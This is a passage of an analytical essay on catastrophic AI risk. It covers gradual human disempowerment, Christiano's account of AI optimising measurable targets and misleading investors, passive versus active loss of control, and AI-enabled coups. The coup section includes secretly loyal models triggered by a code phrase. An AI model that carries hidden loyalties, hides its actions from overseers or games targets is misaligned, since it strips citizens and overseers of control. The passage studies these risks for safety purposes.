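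The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy human communities to support it. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, which became training data, and a few lines of text can now make unrelated models behave similarly. But people did most of the spreading, so the example doesn't show that AI systems can sustain a culture without them.

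If people used one of these systems to make up for influence they had lost in another, they could lose influence in the first as well. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their work. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying against the tax.

### Getting richer while losing influence

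Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. An example with invented numbers shows how relative disempowerment could become absolute.

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
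| Share paid in wages | 60% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Total wages | 60 | 100 | 50 |

In the middle column, workers earn two thirds more than today, although their share of the economy has fallen to a sixth of today's level. Few would feel that anything had gone wrong. In the last column, the economy is a hundred times as large as today's and workers earn only a little less than they do now, but AI companies with far more money might have driven up the price of land and energy. Workers could then be unable to afford food or housing.

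Such an outcome could be permanent. It might be what Stix and colleagues call a strict loss of control, even without a dramatic failure beforehand. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He expects this to involve industries that can together sustain an economy without humans. This extinction scenario therefore presupposes something like Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which is a much higher threshold than AI that can replace office workers.

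### How good the AI has to be

Gradual disempowerment presupposes AI that is cheaper than people and good enough at most of the work that economies and governments need. An AI that processes insurance claims can contribute to it without knowing that it is an AI, hiding its intentions or understanding power. Thousands of specialised systems would have the same effect as one general system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and the competence of the AI involved as "variable". A developer could test a model for dangerous capabilities, find none and still be contributing to gradual disempowerment.

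The threshold is also high because it covers so many kinds of work. As long as some essential tasks still need people, cheap AI can make those people more valuable. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. Workers' bargaining power might therefore depend less on how well AI does the average job than on whether it can do the last few essential tasks. Many of these would probably be manual, given how often robots still fail.

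Cotra's point about strikes applies here too. If a country needed only ten thousand human technicians, most people would have lost their influence well before AI could do every job.

Whether an AI is good enough also depends on how much checking employers want. An AI that makes a serious mistake in one case out of twenty saves little money if a person has to review every case. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to reduce oversight, because companies that insisted on oversight would be slower and more expensive. Companies might therefore hand work to AI before it could do the work reliably, at least where the mistakes cost somebody else money.

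### Christiano's earlier version

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a related process in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of the essay begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning improves systems by trial and error, so it should widen the gap between how well people can achieve the two kinds of goals.

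A police force with powerful AI might lower the number of reported crimes by discouraging complaints, and a company might raise its profits by manipulating customers. Investors might own more and more on paper while AI advisers misled them about what their money was achieving. Christiano expects that for a while people would notice and fix such problems. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for humans to reason about, and people would have to hand the work over to systems that also pursue measurable targets.

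This requires more skill than Kulveit and colleagues' argument does, since the AI must be better at meeting a target than people are at noticing that the target has stopped tracking what they wanted. But it still doesn't require a long-term plan. (The second part of the essay concerns systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to scheming.)

Institutions pursued crude targets before they had AI, and auditors and journalists often caught them. AI could help the auditors too. Christiano's argument works only if the difficulty of checking grows faster than AI improves the checkers' ability to do it. His essay makes this plausible but doesn't establish it.

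### Active and passive loss of control

Both of these arguments describe what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them in any meaningful way. The decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to check, or people may trust the systems so much that they no longer try. In an active loss of control, by contrast, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing.

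Active and passive loss of control have very different capability thresholds. Active loss requires an AI that can overcome people who want to stay in charge, while passive loss requires only that people rely on the AI. People sometimes rely on systems that are wrong, so misplaced trust can lower the threshold for passive loss. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

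*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this reliance could build on itself. Companies first use AI to write emails and handle administration. Once work moves at AI's pace, people need more AI to keep up, and they entrust it with more important decisions. A country whose armed forces rely on AI might be unable to remove the AI without endangering its security. Because reliance grows through many "small, apparently sensible decisions", there may be no obvious moment at which to refuse.

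Research on loss of control often leaves out passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), for example, covers only active loss of control that no human intended. That scope is reasonable for an assessment of how AI agents behave, but it means that reassuring results about power-seeking would provide little evidence about passive loss of control.

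### Coups with AI

People could also lose influence to other people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one participant who imagines most people delegating their decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, which would give the owners more influence over everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from AI takeover.

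Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone trying to seize power illegally needed the cooperation of many others, who might refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and that obeyed only a few people, would remove this protection.

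Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of government or a military commander could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader. The leaders of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that an army or a ministry later adopts. Or a few people inside an AI project or a government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup. The table lists what the AI would need to be able to do in each case.

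| Route to a coup | What the AI must be able to do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Do the work of enough soldiers, police and officials | Hide anything |
| Secret loyalty | Pass inspections, do its official job well, and act when the time comes | Form its own goal |
| Exclusive access | Far outperform what opponents have, for example in hacking, weapons design or strategy | Replace an army at the outset |

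Open loyalty requires the least cunning from the AI but the most machinery. The plotters would only have to replace enough soldiers to manage without those who might refuse orders and to hold off those who might resist. Even so, they would need large numbers of armed robots or drones, and other institutions would see the buildup.

A secretly loyal model that switches to harmful behaviour when it receives a code phrase needs little understanding of its situation, as the "sleeper agents" experiment showed on a small scale. A model that had to judge for itself when to act, while inspectors looked for signs of disloyalty, would need much of the awareness and stealth that a schemer needs, although a person would have chosen its goal.

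The argument from exclusive access presupposes the most capable AI. The size of a group's lead over everyone else matters more than its absolute level of capability, as with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. If rival companies and governments had similar systems, the same abilities would give the group much less power.

In all three cases the AI has to obey. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd is a safeguard, and a model that refused unlawful orders could be one too. Training models to follow every instruction from their owners may therefore make a coup more likely, even if it makes an AI takeover less likely. Training them to respect the law would help only if the plotters couldn't undo that training, and the people who run an AI project are well placed to undo it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most capable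 systems among several parties, and buying AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control excludes a successful coup, because somebody would still control the systems. A regulator that looked only for loss of control could miss it.

### Planning that people supply

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI requires the AI itself to plan and to understand what power would bring. A coup also requires someone to do both, but that could be a human. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals and no understanding of politics. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and decided how to use it. Similarly, an intelligence agency could direct an AI that was superb at hacking and persuasion but never acted without instructions. The agency's staff would decide when to strike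 and when to hide.

The people and the AI together still meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, but it matters which of them has each ability. Someone who tested the AI alone would find no long-term planning and might wrongly conclude that a catastrophe could not happen. On the other hand, human plotters have to communicate and can betray one another, which gives police and journalists a chance to discover the plot.

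People also have limited time and attention. Ten conspirators could choose every target for a few hacking systems, but they couldn't direct a million agents running a country, so they would have to let the AI make most of the smaller plans. The AI would need more planning ability as the group got smaller or the operation got larger. Human direction therefore lowers Carlsmith's threshold but doesn't remove it.

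Gradual disempowerment needs even less planning, since nobody has to intend or foresee it. Competition rewards the companies and governments that replace people with AI.

### Ownership and votes

An obvious objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If AI made the economy ten times larger, even a small shareholder might become rich, and voters could demand a share for everyone else.

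Ownership may protect wealth better than it protects influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example supports a claim of relative rather than absolute disempowerment. Their lasting wealth is less reassuring for people who start without land or shares.

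Voting could become less meaningful without anyone abolishing it. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them on new laws, draft those laws and explain existing ones, while other AI systems carried the laws out. But states don't always stop serving citizens when they find another source of income. Norway was a democracy before it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its people to work and pay taxes, but it does suggest that strong institutions could last for some time after the original reasons for them had weakened.

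### Warnings from aligned AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole could drift away from human interests even if every AI followed its instructions. If developers build AI that does what people want, it could presumably warn them that they were losing influence. A warning would help people who didn't know what was happening, but it wouldn't stop them from competing. For example, a company whose AI warns that replacing the staff will weaken workers everywhere might agree and replace them anyway, since a competitor would otherwise do it first.

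AI could also help with the competition by negotiating and monitoring agreements that people couldn't manage alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns against relying on such help for every problem, because some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, an agreement to share power may be possible only before anyone has gained a decisive lead. And in a coup, the most capable AI might be aligned with the plotters.

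### Time to correct mistakes

Slow change should also give people time to react. Governments eventually restricted tobacco even though the industry had spent decades using its money to influence policy and public opinion. Similarly, a fall in wages or a scandal involving an AI-run ministry might lead voters to insist on human workers and officials.

Christiano doubts that there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and experts would disagree about whether the changes were bad. A country that stopped using AI might quickly fall behind its rivals. The change might also be gradual but fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration in technology to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

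The gradual scenarios also rely on technology advancing without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of them, says both assume this. If AI put large numbers of people out of work, the political reaction might slow AI development before AI could do the remaining jobs. Those who expect disempowerment therefore have to explain why the reaction would come too late or fail. Their best answer is competition between countries, but that answer would be much weaker if the leading countries reached an agreement they could enforce.

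The tobacco case also took decades, during which the government still needed smokers as workers, taxpayers and voters. People have never had to correct a harmful trend after losing that kind of leverage, so past success is better evidence about the early stages of disempowerment than about the late ones.

### Adoption and employment by early 2026

Workers are using AI more, but by early 2026 there was little sign that it had replaced them in general. The share of workers in the United States using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% about six months later. By another measure, which gives lower figures, use ranged from 18% in the information industry to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

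National studies of Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment. The clearest effect is on early-career workers. Several studies found that their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Companies may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff, which would later leave fewer people with the skills to supervise AI.

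Freelance work shows substitution more directly. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. In most workplace experiments, AI raised productivity by 15 to 30%. An employer can use such a gain to produce more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer people, so the gain alone doesn't show that AI is replacing workers.

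These figures show that AI hasn't displaced most workers, but they are weak evidence about how close it is to being able to do so. Companies take time to reorganise, so AI may already be good enough for jobs that people still hold. Companies can also adopt AI that turns out not to be good enough. And if wages and employment don't fall until AI can do the last essential tasks, as in the model Kulveit and colleagues use, the figures could look healthy until shortly before the threshold.

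The figures also measure jobs, not influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and what part they play in law, policy and security. Assessing the risk of a coup would require knowing how many soldiers and officials a government could do without and who controls the systems that would replace them, neither of which employment data measure.
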